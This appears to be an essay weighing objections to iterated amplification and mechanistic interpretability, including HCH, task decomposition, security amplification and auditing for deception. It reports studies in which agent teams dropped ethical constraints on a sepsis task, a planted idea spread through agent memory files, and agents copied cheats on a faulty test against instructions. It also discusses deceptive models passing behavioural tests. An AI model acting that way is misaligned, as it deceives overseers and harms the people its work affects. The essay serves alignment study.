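# Objections to Iterated Amplification and Interpretability as Ways to Align AI

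## What are iterated amplification and interpretability supposed to achieve?

Iterated amplification and mechanistic interpretability are two lines of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Iterated amplification is a training scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano developed from about 2016. It is meant to let people supervise systems more capable than they are by combining many small judgments that people can make. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal representations and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Researchers hope to make AI safer by understanding these computations instead of judging a network by its behaviour alone.

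When Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. He uses "alignment" narrowly to mean that a system is trying to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is still aligned, but one that books the right train to win access to its employer's bank account is not, even though it has done nothing wrong so far.

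In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano separated two worries that people often conflate. One is that for many tasks nobody has a test for whether an answer was right, so training cannot select for right answers. The other is that even someone who knows exactly what good behaviour is may be unable to tell a system that shares the operators' aim from one that has some other aim and behaves well for the time being. Either problem could be enough to make alignment fail. Iterated amplification is mainly meant to address the first, and interpretability the second.

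### The missing test, and why Christiano works on ordinary machine learning

Machine learning needs a training signal, such as a label or score, that separates better behaviour from worse. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But a single person can't design a city's transit system or understand enough of someone else's design to judge it, and the same is true of managing the security of a large computer network. They called such tasks "beyond human scale". The results of a transit design take about ten years to become clear, so developers tend to use a proxy they can measure now, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that strongly optimises for reported satisfaction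 may learn to maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Christiano set out to solve this problem for AI built with today's kind of machine learning, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. This approach is called prosaic alignment. In 2016 he put the chance that such methods would lead to human-level AI at only "more than 10%". He still thought the work was worth doing, because it could start at once and he expected most of the lessons to carry over to whatever people eventually built. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had a nearly rigorous enough argument for this. He added that if it were true, good evidence for it would be valuable, since the world would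 then have to rely on coordination between AI developers. Ten years later the leading systems are still large neural networks trained on data and rewards, so the assumption behind prosaic alignment has held up better than his odds suggested.

He also insisted that an aligned system be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as an unaligned one. If safety makes systems much less capable or more expensive, developers who skimp on it gain an advantage, and a few of them might overtake everyone who was careful.

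*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, places training methods on a spectrum. At one end, a developer rewards a model for outcomes and lets it work out how to achieve them. Such a model can discover strategies that no person would think of, but it optimises whatever proxy the developer specified. At the other end, the developer trains a model to imitate a person. This is much safer because the model stays within the range of known human behaviour, but for the same reason it does not get much beyond human ability, so imitation alone is not competitive. Christiano asked whether a developer could start with imitation and still reach superhuman performance.

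### The loop

Cotra explains iterated amplification using the example of a personal assistant. The example starts with a person, H, and a model, A[0], that has learned by imitation to do an assistant's tasks roughly as H would. A[0] is no cleverer than H, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies of it.

In the **amplification step**, H takes on a harder job with those copies as staff. One copy finds a time for a client's recurring meetings, another orders lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H puts the results together. Cotra writes this whole team as Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H alone. In the **distillation step**, the developer trains a new model, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the team does slowly. Then H goes back to work with copies of A[1], that team trains A[2], and so on:

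A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The overseer is the person or system whose judgments train or check a model. In ordinary training from human feedback, the overseer is a person. In iterated amplification, it is the team of H and the copies of A[n], so the overseer becomes more capable as the model does, even though H stays the same person.

Christiano and his co-authors work through a comparison of two transit designs that shows how the ability builds up. Part of the comparison is deciding which design costs less. H cannot tell immediately, but can ask what each design would cost to build and maintain, how much disruption construction would cause, and how to weigh costs today against costs far in the future. The question about building costs splits again into which finished projects resemble this one, what they cost, and how the new project differs. Further splitting leads to questions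 that a person can settle by looking something up. In the early rounds, the model learns to answer only those. Once it answers them reliably, H can combine a few of the answers into an estimate of the building cost, and the model learns to produce that estimate directly. A few rounds later, H is combining whole estimates like this one.

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), states that iterated amplification assumes a person can name the smaller pieces that make up a task or part of one, and can do very small instances of the task unaided. If the task is defending a computer network, the pieces might be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. A very small instance would be deciding whether one line in a log file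 looks suspicious.

No one writes down a goal for the model to maximise in this process. Whether disruption to a neighbourhood matters more than a lower cost is a value judgment, which H makes when combining the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn such values along with the skill.

Because H's time is scarce, H answers only a sample of questions, with the current model's help. The developers record H's subquestions and final answers and train a second model, H′, to predict them. H′ then takes H's place and produces many question-and-answer pairs for training the main model. H′ needs far less data than the main model because it learns only how to split questions into subquestions and combine the answers. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) tested this method on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of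 the person.

The scheme asks little of any one round. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, the team still has something to teach, and the copies can work one after another if the task does not divide into parallel parts. The gains then compound. A reader of Cotra's post did the count for a team of one person and two copies of the model. Let N(n) be the number of people whose joint work A[n] imitates, and let A[0] be useless, so that N(0) = 0. Each round adds one person and doubles what was there before:

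N(n+1) = 2N(n) + 1, and therefore N(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

After ten rounds the model imitates 1,023 people, and after twenty rounds more than a million, while still answering in a single pass. These figures are based on perfect distillation and a useless initial model, as in the 2018 experiments. Cotra's A[0] is already close to human level, but the scheme doesn't need such a strong starting point, since H can ignore a bad assistant in the early rounds.

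### HCH and AlphaGo Zero

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for what the loop would approach if nothing went wrong. Suppose a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answers he would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, without end. This tree of Hughs may settle questions far beyond any one of them if each answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, but if each passes the question along unchanged, it never gets answered.

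HCH serves as a standard for trained models, though nobody could build it. Christiano offered it as his best exact specification of a person's considered judgment, while granting that it had plenty of problems. If HCH would be wise and well-intentioned, a trained model that comes close to it has a chance of being so too. Better training cannot help if HCH itself would go wrong. Besides competence, Christiano mainly wants HCH to have corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and to keep its operators informed and in charge. A corrigible system leaves people in control even when it calculates that taking over would serve their long-term interests better.

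A similar loop had already worked for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength after three days of play against itself, without studying any human games. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* described its training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification", and Christiano drew the comparison himself in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of October 2017. The program learns a function, p, that quickly suggests good moves, and another, v, that estimates who will win from a given position. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of a search that uses p and v to look ahead along promising lines. This is the amplification step, because the search finds better moves than p would alone. The program then trains p to predict what the search will choose, which is the distillation step. A better p makes the next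 search stronger, which gives p better moves to imitate, and this continues until the search no longer changes which moves p would choose.

Christiano acknowledged one limit to the comparison. The rules of Go determine who wins, so p is judged by an outside standard however strange its play becomes. Iterated amplification has no such standard and relies on H's judgment in splitting tasks and recombining the results. Christiano also did not want to use tree search outside Go, because a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting an already well-meaning model "think longer" would preserve it.

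Cotra lists three conditions that she considers necessary, but probably not sufficient, for iterated amplification to work. Distillation must preserve alignment, so that a model trained on an aligned team does not develop aims of its own. Amplification must also preserve alignment, so that a team of aligned copies does not act as a misaligned whole. And at least some people must be capable enough that, with unlimited time, memory and assistants like themselves, they could eventually solve any problem that a far greater intelligence could solve. A related proposal called debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides, relies on a similar recursion, but its subanswers come from a debater defending a side rather than from independent copies trained simply to answer.

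### Looking inside the network

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the team's answers, but a model may do so for many different reasons, so a misaligned model may look like an aligned one. Inner misalignment is a trained model's pursuit of a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A deceptive model is a more specific case, which behaves well under observation in order to pursue a different goal later. Black-box methods, which test only a model's inputs and outputs, are poorly suited to detecting such a model because it behaves well in order to pass the tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this as a main reason for studying a model's internals. They write that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and that training on human ratings or having testers attack the model is not a robust defence against deception.

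*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability research by its goal. Other kinds measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output, or look for high-level concepts in a network. Mechanistic interpretability ultimately aims for a complete account of the network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode.

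The basic unit of study in interpretability is the feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for one concept. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected text-processing networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, and others that tracked brackets or the length of a line. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out one computation. Some image networks, for instance, have one feature for dogs facing left, another for dogs facing right, and a third that responds when either is active, so that together they recognise a dog facing either way.

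A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activity. To find out whether a model represents the length of a sentence, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through it, records the activity at one layer, trains the classifier to predict length from that activity, and tests it on new sentences. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

A sparse autoencoder does not need to be told. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the activity at some point in the model. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In the standard version its training minimises

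‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises active features, and the number λ fixes how heavily, so the network learns to make do with a handful. Given a sentence about a storm that delays a ferry, it might turn several thousand numbers into three active features, for bad weather, boats and lateness. The labels come afterwards, from people or models who look at what makes each feature respond. By the middle of 2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features in this way from models with billions of parameters.

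### What interpretability is for

The most influential early account of how interpretability could make AI safe is Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team at the time, and he warned readers that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a model, its developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they had to see what it had learned. If they found a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard the model and train another. To make auditing more reliable, his team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to find the change by examining the network's internals,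 without looking at its errors. Hubinger limited the claim for auditing to models that are not actively trying to deceive the tools.

The second use Olah saw for interpretability was deliberate design. Engineers who know why their models work could build them on purpose instead of by trial and error, and Olah expected this to change their habits. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood don't notice that a structural analysis is missing until they have seen one. The third use was feedback on process. A developer could reward a model for reaching its answer in the right way, as a teacher asks students to show their work. The fourth was what he called microscope AI, where people train a model to predict, never let it act, and examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. Olah doubted that this could compete with systems that act.

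All of these uses require faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. Olah was unusually hopeful that explanations could be faithful. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into source code, and thought the result might be as long as the Linux kernel but still faithful and readable. He also guessed that very simple models are easy to read, while somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need. Beyond that size, he expected concepts to become clearer up to about human level and then turn alien. His evidence came from image networks, where the stronger InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

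Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later collected the arguments in circulation, nineteen by his count, in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a few hours. A small discussion group informally rated general help with alignment research highest, a use that Hubinger's post does not single out. Interpretability would help by showing researchers why a model gave a bad answer. Auditing for deception came second, general auditing third, and microscope AI near the bottom. Nanda thought detecting deception was a much lower bar than a full audit and might be possible even if researchers could only recognise features and circuits in scattered parts of a model.

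Nanda's group disagreed about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda preferred to keep them out of training and inspect the finished model. Training on outputs gives a model no feedback about how its internals look, so even a model that behaves faultlessly may not have learned to disguise them. He compared the model to a person whose mind is being read by aliens. Even if the person knew it was happening, they would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that the aliens' instruments would miss. Others in the group wanted to use the tools during training, where they might steer a model away from deception while it was still too unsophisticated to evade them.

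Researchers also hope to use interpretability to correct models. If they can locate a piece of knowledge or a tendency in a network, they may be able to edit it there, or steer the model by pushing its activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Barez and colleagues treat both editing and steering as safety applications, alongside monitoring a model's internals in use. They also distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims at complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which aims only for tools that improve some safety-relevant task. An objection can defeat the ambitious programme while leaving the pragmatic one largely unaffected.

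### Why each proposal needs the other

The distilled model, A[n+1], does not contain the tree of questions that produced its training data. Christiano and colleagues stressed that it may solve a problem in a totally different way from the team it learned from, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They saw this as a strength, since working through the pieces separately is often inefficient. But the overseer can therefore learn little about what A[n+1] is doing from the team's transcripts, even if the transcripts are sound.

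Christiano's scheme therefore needs an overseer with some insight into the model it trains, which alignment researchers call informed oversight. When a reader of his AlphaGo Zero post commented that safe distillation looked like the hardest part of the approach, a reply suggested transparency, formal verification and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Christiano told AI Impacts that he was optimistic about the same three approaches for inner alignment. Nanda's list includes this use of transparency, which was the fifth most popular entry with his group. Every round of a recursive scheme like Christiano's would include a check that the new model is aligned. Hubinger suggested rewarding the model for being transparent to an amplified overseer. He also hoped that the overseer could follow, in terms of concepts, what had changed in the model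 during training.

Amplification could also help interpretability. Olah expected interpretability to get harder once a model's concepts stopped being human ones. Hubinger thought this difficulty might only reflect the limits of a human reader, and that an amplified overseer might keep understanding models well past that point. Nanda's list includes a version of the same idea, in which people first build aligned AI at about human level and then use it to interpret more powerful systems.

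Combining the proposals in this way means that no one has to understand a mind far more capable than their own. The team of H and A[n] has to examine only A[n+1], a model trained to do what that team can already do. A[n+1] gets no other examination before its copies join H as the overseer of A[n+2].

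## Is a system of trustworthy parts itself trustworthy?

Iterated amplification can work only if a team of aligned copies acts as an aligned whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that it would. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains his March 2018 objections to Christiano's scheme and Christiano's point-by-point replies. Yudkowsky warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse, so he could find no version of the scheme in which every part worked at once. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, but did not see why Yudkowsky seemed to think they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

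Much of the exchange is about how well a model can imitate a person. But Yudkowsky also had an objection that would hold even if every imitation were perfect.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what a very large team of small aligned agents would look like. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass questions to one another by phone number, with nobody having any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If the room understands Chinese but the person inside does not, then when the room orders dinner, the person can't make it choose the dish they would like. Yudkowsky thought that the good intentions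 of people in a bureaucracy could be just as powerless.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's good intentions can guide only what that person understands.
2. A team that solves problems far beyond its members understands things that no member does.
3. So the members' good intentions do not, by themselves, guide what the team does with that understanding.

To illustrate the second premise, Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then stop for good. He asked whether a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (the rates at which slopes change) without writing out the enormous table of them. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it to someone without calculus, the way acceleration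 explains a second derivative. If the workers did invent it, he thought, they would be operating a machine whose program they could not read. Letting them break the rules when their conscience demanded it would not help, because they couldn't tell whether the method was being used for good or evil.

A team of aligned members might still be aligned, but a defender needs a further premise to show it, and Yudkowsky said he did not know which one Christiano had in mind. He also granted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He had doubts about workers who each worked for only one day, and about starting agents less capable than an average person. Christiano needed one-day workers because nobody could collect enough training examples that each took a month.

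One could challenge the first premise, since people often manage things they do not understand. A hospital director who knows nothing about anaesthesia can still notice that too many patients are dying. Similarly, H could ask part of the tree whether anyone is using a new method to do harm. But the answer would come from other one-day workers, so it would be useful only if they could recognise harm without understanding the method. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks such as transit design, where the results arrive too late or are too hard for one person to judge.

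### Does Christiano supply the missing premise?

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures" rather than simply appearing in a large system. Such pressures exist when something in the system is searching for outcomes by a harmful standard. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing that kind of search, and repeat.

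This argument has the right form, because if misalignment comes only from problematic optimization, and neither the agents nor the way of combining them adds any, then the team is aligned even though nobody sees the whole. But somebody has to recognise problematic optimization when it starts. Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough team might amount to a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies whatever scores best, with the workers' approval as the score. He expected such a search to find ways of manipulating the workers. Christiano agreed that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", and that if they did, amplification would have achieved nothing.

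Christiano's post *Universality and security amplification* has a more mundane example. Someone in the tree asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. The next question is which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues its current picture of the user's values instead of staying open to correction. Christiano concluded that the people in the tree would have to be more than sensible: they would have to know which kinds of optimization undermine corrigibility and avoid setting them off. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he was optimistic mainly because he expected theoretical progress on the question.

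Christiano replaced a false general law with a narrower condition that may be true, but he had no test for whether a given tree meets it. Without a test, "no problematic optimization" is nearly a synonym for "aligned". But Yudkowsky had not shown that a team must use problematic optimization to become very capable. Christiano traced this disagreement to whether difficult thinking can be split into small tasks, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

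*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rates the risk that a main system will exploit the weaker systems that help to train or check it, and distinguishes its ability to do so from its incentive. For the imitative form of iterated amplification, it rates the ability high, the incentive low and the overall risk medium. For debate, it rates the ability medium, the incentive high and the overall risk high. These ratings are subjective, but they fit Christiano's view that capability alone does not make a system turn on its overseer.

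Yudkowsky ended by listing what he would have to believe, all at once, before taking a practical interest in the scheme. One condition was that the imitations could be combined into a very powerful system that kept their alignment. The others concerned the quality of the imitations, the time available, and the resources needed to find a trustworthy imitator. He did not think the conditions could be met without starting from an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought people rarely had ideas that directly addressed any part of the problem.

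### What happens in teams of copies

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single model with a team of copies of it on 12 tasks in consulting and software. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the ethical standards their models had been trained on. Transcripts suggested that agents working on a narrow piece of a problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and that aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

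In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They used five Claude models, and in the software tasks they compared one coding agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy managed the team, splitting the job into eight modules and giving one to each of the other copies, which could not message each other. In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed for the first goal exceeded the budget, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

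With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Across the two tasks, however, the gap did not consistently grow with capability. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

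The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment relies on correlations, however, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments with remedies are more direct evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Teams did much better when one coder was in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and the manager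 wrote a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's range.

These results support Yudkowsky's starting point, since a concern that a model raises when working alone can disappear when copies of it divide up the job. But they do not reproduce the case he was most worried about, in which the task is beyond every member of the team. Any of the nine copies could have understood the finished sepsis program. Often they did not look, or treated what they found as someone else's job, so it helped to give one of them an overall view and the power to act. No member could fill that role if the task were beyond them all. The experiments also differ from iterated amplification because the manager handed out modules and could not edit the result, whereas H combines the answers personally. A careful H might catch what the manager missed, at least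 on tasks of this size.

### Messages that spread because they persuade

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has described an unintended optimization pressure that could arise in HCH. Someone far down the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the person above would pass it on, whether or not it is true. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and people at each level would have to choose which to pass further up. The messages that reached the top would have been selected at many levels for getting passed on. Wentworth argued that this could happen even if everyone in the tree were well-intentioned and trying their best.

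A simple calculation shows how persuasive a message would have to be. Suppose that each person asks k subquestions, the tree has d levels below the top, a fraction p of the people at the bottom send a stray message, and each person above passes it on with probability s. The expected number to reach the top is

p(ks)ᵈ.

If everyone asks ten subquestions, this number grows with the depth of the tree whenever s is more than one in ten. With six levels, there are a million people at the bottom. If one in ten thousand of them sends a stray message, and each message has an even chance of surviving each level, one or two will reach the top. The formula leaves out competition between messages, which would favour the most persuasive. It also treats each reader's decision as independent, but every reader in HCH is the same person, so an argument that convinces H once will probably convince H again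 at the next level. H's one defence is to throw away any reply that does not answer the question. That would stop a blatant appeal, but not a persuasive error presented as an answer.

Wentworth drew partly on his experience of companies, in a post he labelled deliberately one-sided. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that companies are a poor guide, because economists explain most of the inefficiency of organisations by their members wanting different things, which gives each a reason to exaggerate their own contribution, for example. Copies of one person share the same values, and HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour, so Dai asked why these advantages would not be enough. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who were mostly on the same side, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought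 Wentworth was too confident about this particular reason for doubting it.

I think Dai's point counts against comparisons with office politics more than it counts against selection.

Selection only requires that people pass on some messages more readily than others, and shared values do not prevent that. But Wentworth did not expect such selection to cripple a group of copies of himself, since they would be looking out for it. He was also more hopeful about versions of HCH that could test their answers by experiment.

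In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos and colleagues put a self-spreading idea in one agent's standing instructions. That agent persuaded other agents through ordinary messages, and they saved the idea in files, so it survived when their memory was reset. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas, which fits Wentworth's concession.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task that could not be done. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who could see that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94%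 cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. But in smaller teams, warnings worked far better before the check had accepted a cheat than afterwards. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

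The agents in each network were copies with no rival interests, so shared values alone did not stop a bad method from spreading. But the faulty test gave each agent a reason to cheat, and the agents could learn how from a teammate's code. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of one kind. The networks also differ from HCH, where people do not see the work of others at their own level. In iterated amplification, a bad method would be more likely to spread through distillation. If H accepts a flawed answer, the next model is trained on it, and every copy of that model may learn from it. Vaid did not test this, and calls the effect of accepted cheats in training data an open problem.

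### A tree that can run any program

Christiano had already identified selection among the patterns that spread through a group as a possible problem, and he hoped that two further techniques would deal with it. One of them, reliability amplification, is meant for random failures. If each copy of a person goes wrong on one day in a million, a large group will rarely contain more than one bad member at a time, and the others can outvote it. Voting doesn't help against what Christiano called an attack, a sequence of messages that would make any copy stop cooperating, because copies who read the same misleading argument will all be misled.

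For attacks he proposed security amplification, which combines many corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The group splits each question into simpler ones, until no member sees anything complicated enough to contain an attack. To measure complexity, *Universality and security amplification* imagines asking a well-meaning person for a random question. If μ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with Q, its complexity is

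k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Half the time, the person thinks of a larger question and picks a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. A subquestion that belongs to many larger questions is therefore fairly probable and counts as simple. For instance, someone might ask when an event happened to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than the original as long as the chance of guessing the original from it is no more than 1/(2N). With 16 subquestions, each must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

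Splitting would stop at questions too simple to divide, and these would have to be safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could generate about two million test questions in a year. He was fairly comfortable assuming that a hundred million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none. He was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected someone to find a better definition.

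When Christiano offered a prize in the spring of 2018 for evidence that his approach was doomed, one reader objected that this protects the members without protecting the group. A tree of people who pass messages and follow instructions could easily be Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. The essay *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that almost any reasonably complex system will have this property unless someone actively prevents it. An attacker could then hide a program in the input. One person would read a symbol, another would look up what to do next, and a third would write down the result. Each step would be harmless and nobody would have been corrupted, but the tree would produce whatever the attacker wanted. The reader compared this to a known way of breaking into computers, in which the attacker strings together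 fragments of the program already there instead of adding code. The reader also argued, crediting William Saunders, that people who see only small pieces of the input may find it harder to notice such an attack.

A system that can run any program need not run every program it is given. A text editor, for example, will normally display a malicious program without executing it, even though the computer could run it. Similarly, people in the tree could treat the input as something to describe and never as instructions to follow. The reader acknowledged that a particular tree need not be Turing-complete, but suspected that any tree able to answer general questions would be. The objection therefore shows that checking the members one at a time cannot establish that a tree is safe, but it leaves open whether a safe and useful tree exists. Christiano wrote that security amplification required, among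 other things, an argument that a group is corrigible whenever its members are. His measure of complexity does not provide that argument, and he described the question as open.

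## Can difficult thinking be split into small tasks?

A tree of copies could be completely trustworthy and still be of little use if important questions cannot be split into pieces that the copies can handle.

### What has to be true

Suppose a worker, H, has a time limit, such as one day. A question is level 0 if H can answer it well alone within the limit. A question is level n + 1 if, within the limit, H can work out which questions from lower levels to ask and, given good answers to them, answer the original question well. Iterated amplification assumes that every question people need answered has a level. To be competitive, it also needs the number of levels and subquestions to stay manageable.

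A question might have no level because H cannot see what to ask, or because answering it requires holding more in mind at once than H can take in within a day. Wentworth doubted the assumption but granted that many problems split well, as production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products show. He was also more hopeful about splitting problems in mathematics than problems that involve the real world. But a scheme that relies mainly on splitting to align AI has to split every subproblem of alignment, then every subproblem of those, and he thought a single piece that people can't split could ruin the result.

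If a job has 1,000 necessary pieces, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being manageable, the chance that all of them are is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because H needs only one good way of splitting a question. If one piece is too hard, H can go back and divide the question differently, so that piece prevents an answer only if every way of dividing the question includes it.

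### Wentworth's evidence from working life

Wentworth argued mostly from the experience of ordinary companies. He thought that anyone who had done intellectual work in a firm of more than a dozen people would know how badly people split such work. One of his examples is a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two could together. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he saw no good general solution.

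An engineer who replied to him gave a more specific reason. Ten people can design a better device than one, but in the engineer's experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understandings of the project largely overlap. The best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappears when someone realises that the customer wanted something slightly different. The engineer expected that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely, because none of them would know enough to notice such things.

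Another reader objected that large companies achieve things that individuals cannot, often by having different people work on different parts. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people working for a month can do more than one person, but said the comparison was wrong because iterated amplification needs them to do it without anyone taking on a large share of the thinking.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that copies of one model would have advantages that employees lack. Developers could work out an elaborate procedure for cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree could also grow far larger than any company. Wentworth accepted the first point, but thought that people should then already be testing such procedures on human teams. He didn't accept that size was an advantage, because organisations seem to get worse as they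 grow. Size probably wouldn't help with the engineer's kind of problem, since the worker who knows about the laser still wouldn't know about the algorithm.

### Rules that people use but cannot state

Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in 2018, when Christiano was offering his prize for objections. People sometimes think about a problem for hours or years, and then a solution comes to them without their knowing how. Dai supposed that the brain was building and testing ways of looking at the problem and using them to guide a search. But people cannot observe the rules that guide this search, so they cannot write them down as subquestions for somebody else.

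Translation is hard to split up for the same reason. A good translator picks a phrase because it sounds right, after years of hearing both languages, and can't turn that judgment into instructions for workers who each see a few words. People in the 2018 discussion accepted that a tree restricted to very small pieces would translate worse than a human. Larger pieces would solve this, but security amplification needs small ones. Dai concluded that, depending on the size of the pieces, the scheme could be aligned or match the best performance, but not both.

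Christiano narrowed his aim to finding safe counterparts for particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Copying human expertise was a different technique with its own problems, and he did not think they all had clean answers. Dai then applied the objection to reinforcement learning. It would presumably produce creative systems one day, and an amplified system would have to keep up with them even though H could not explain how creative search works. Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, amplification can too, because the team can carry out the search itself. Dai pointed out that such a search would take exponentially long.

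### How distillation makes a deep search affordable

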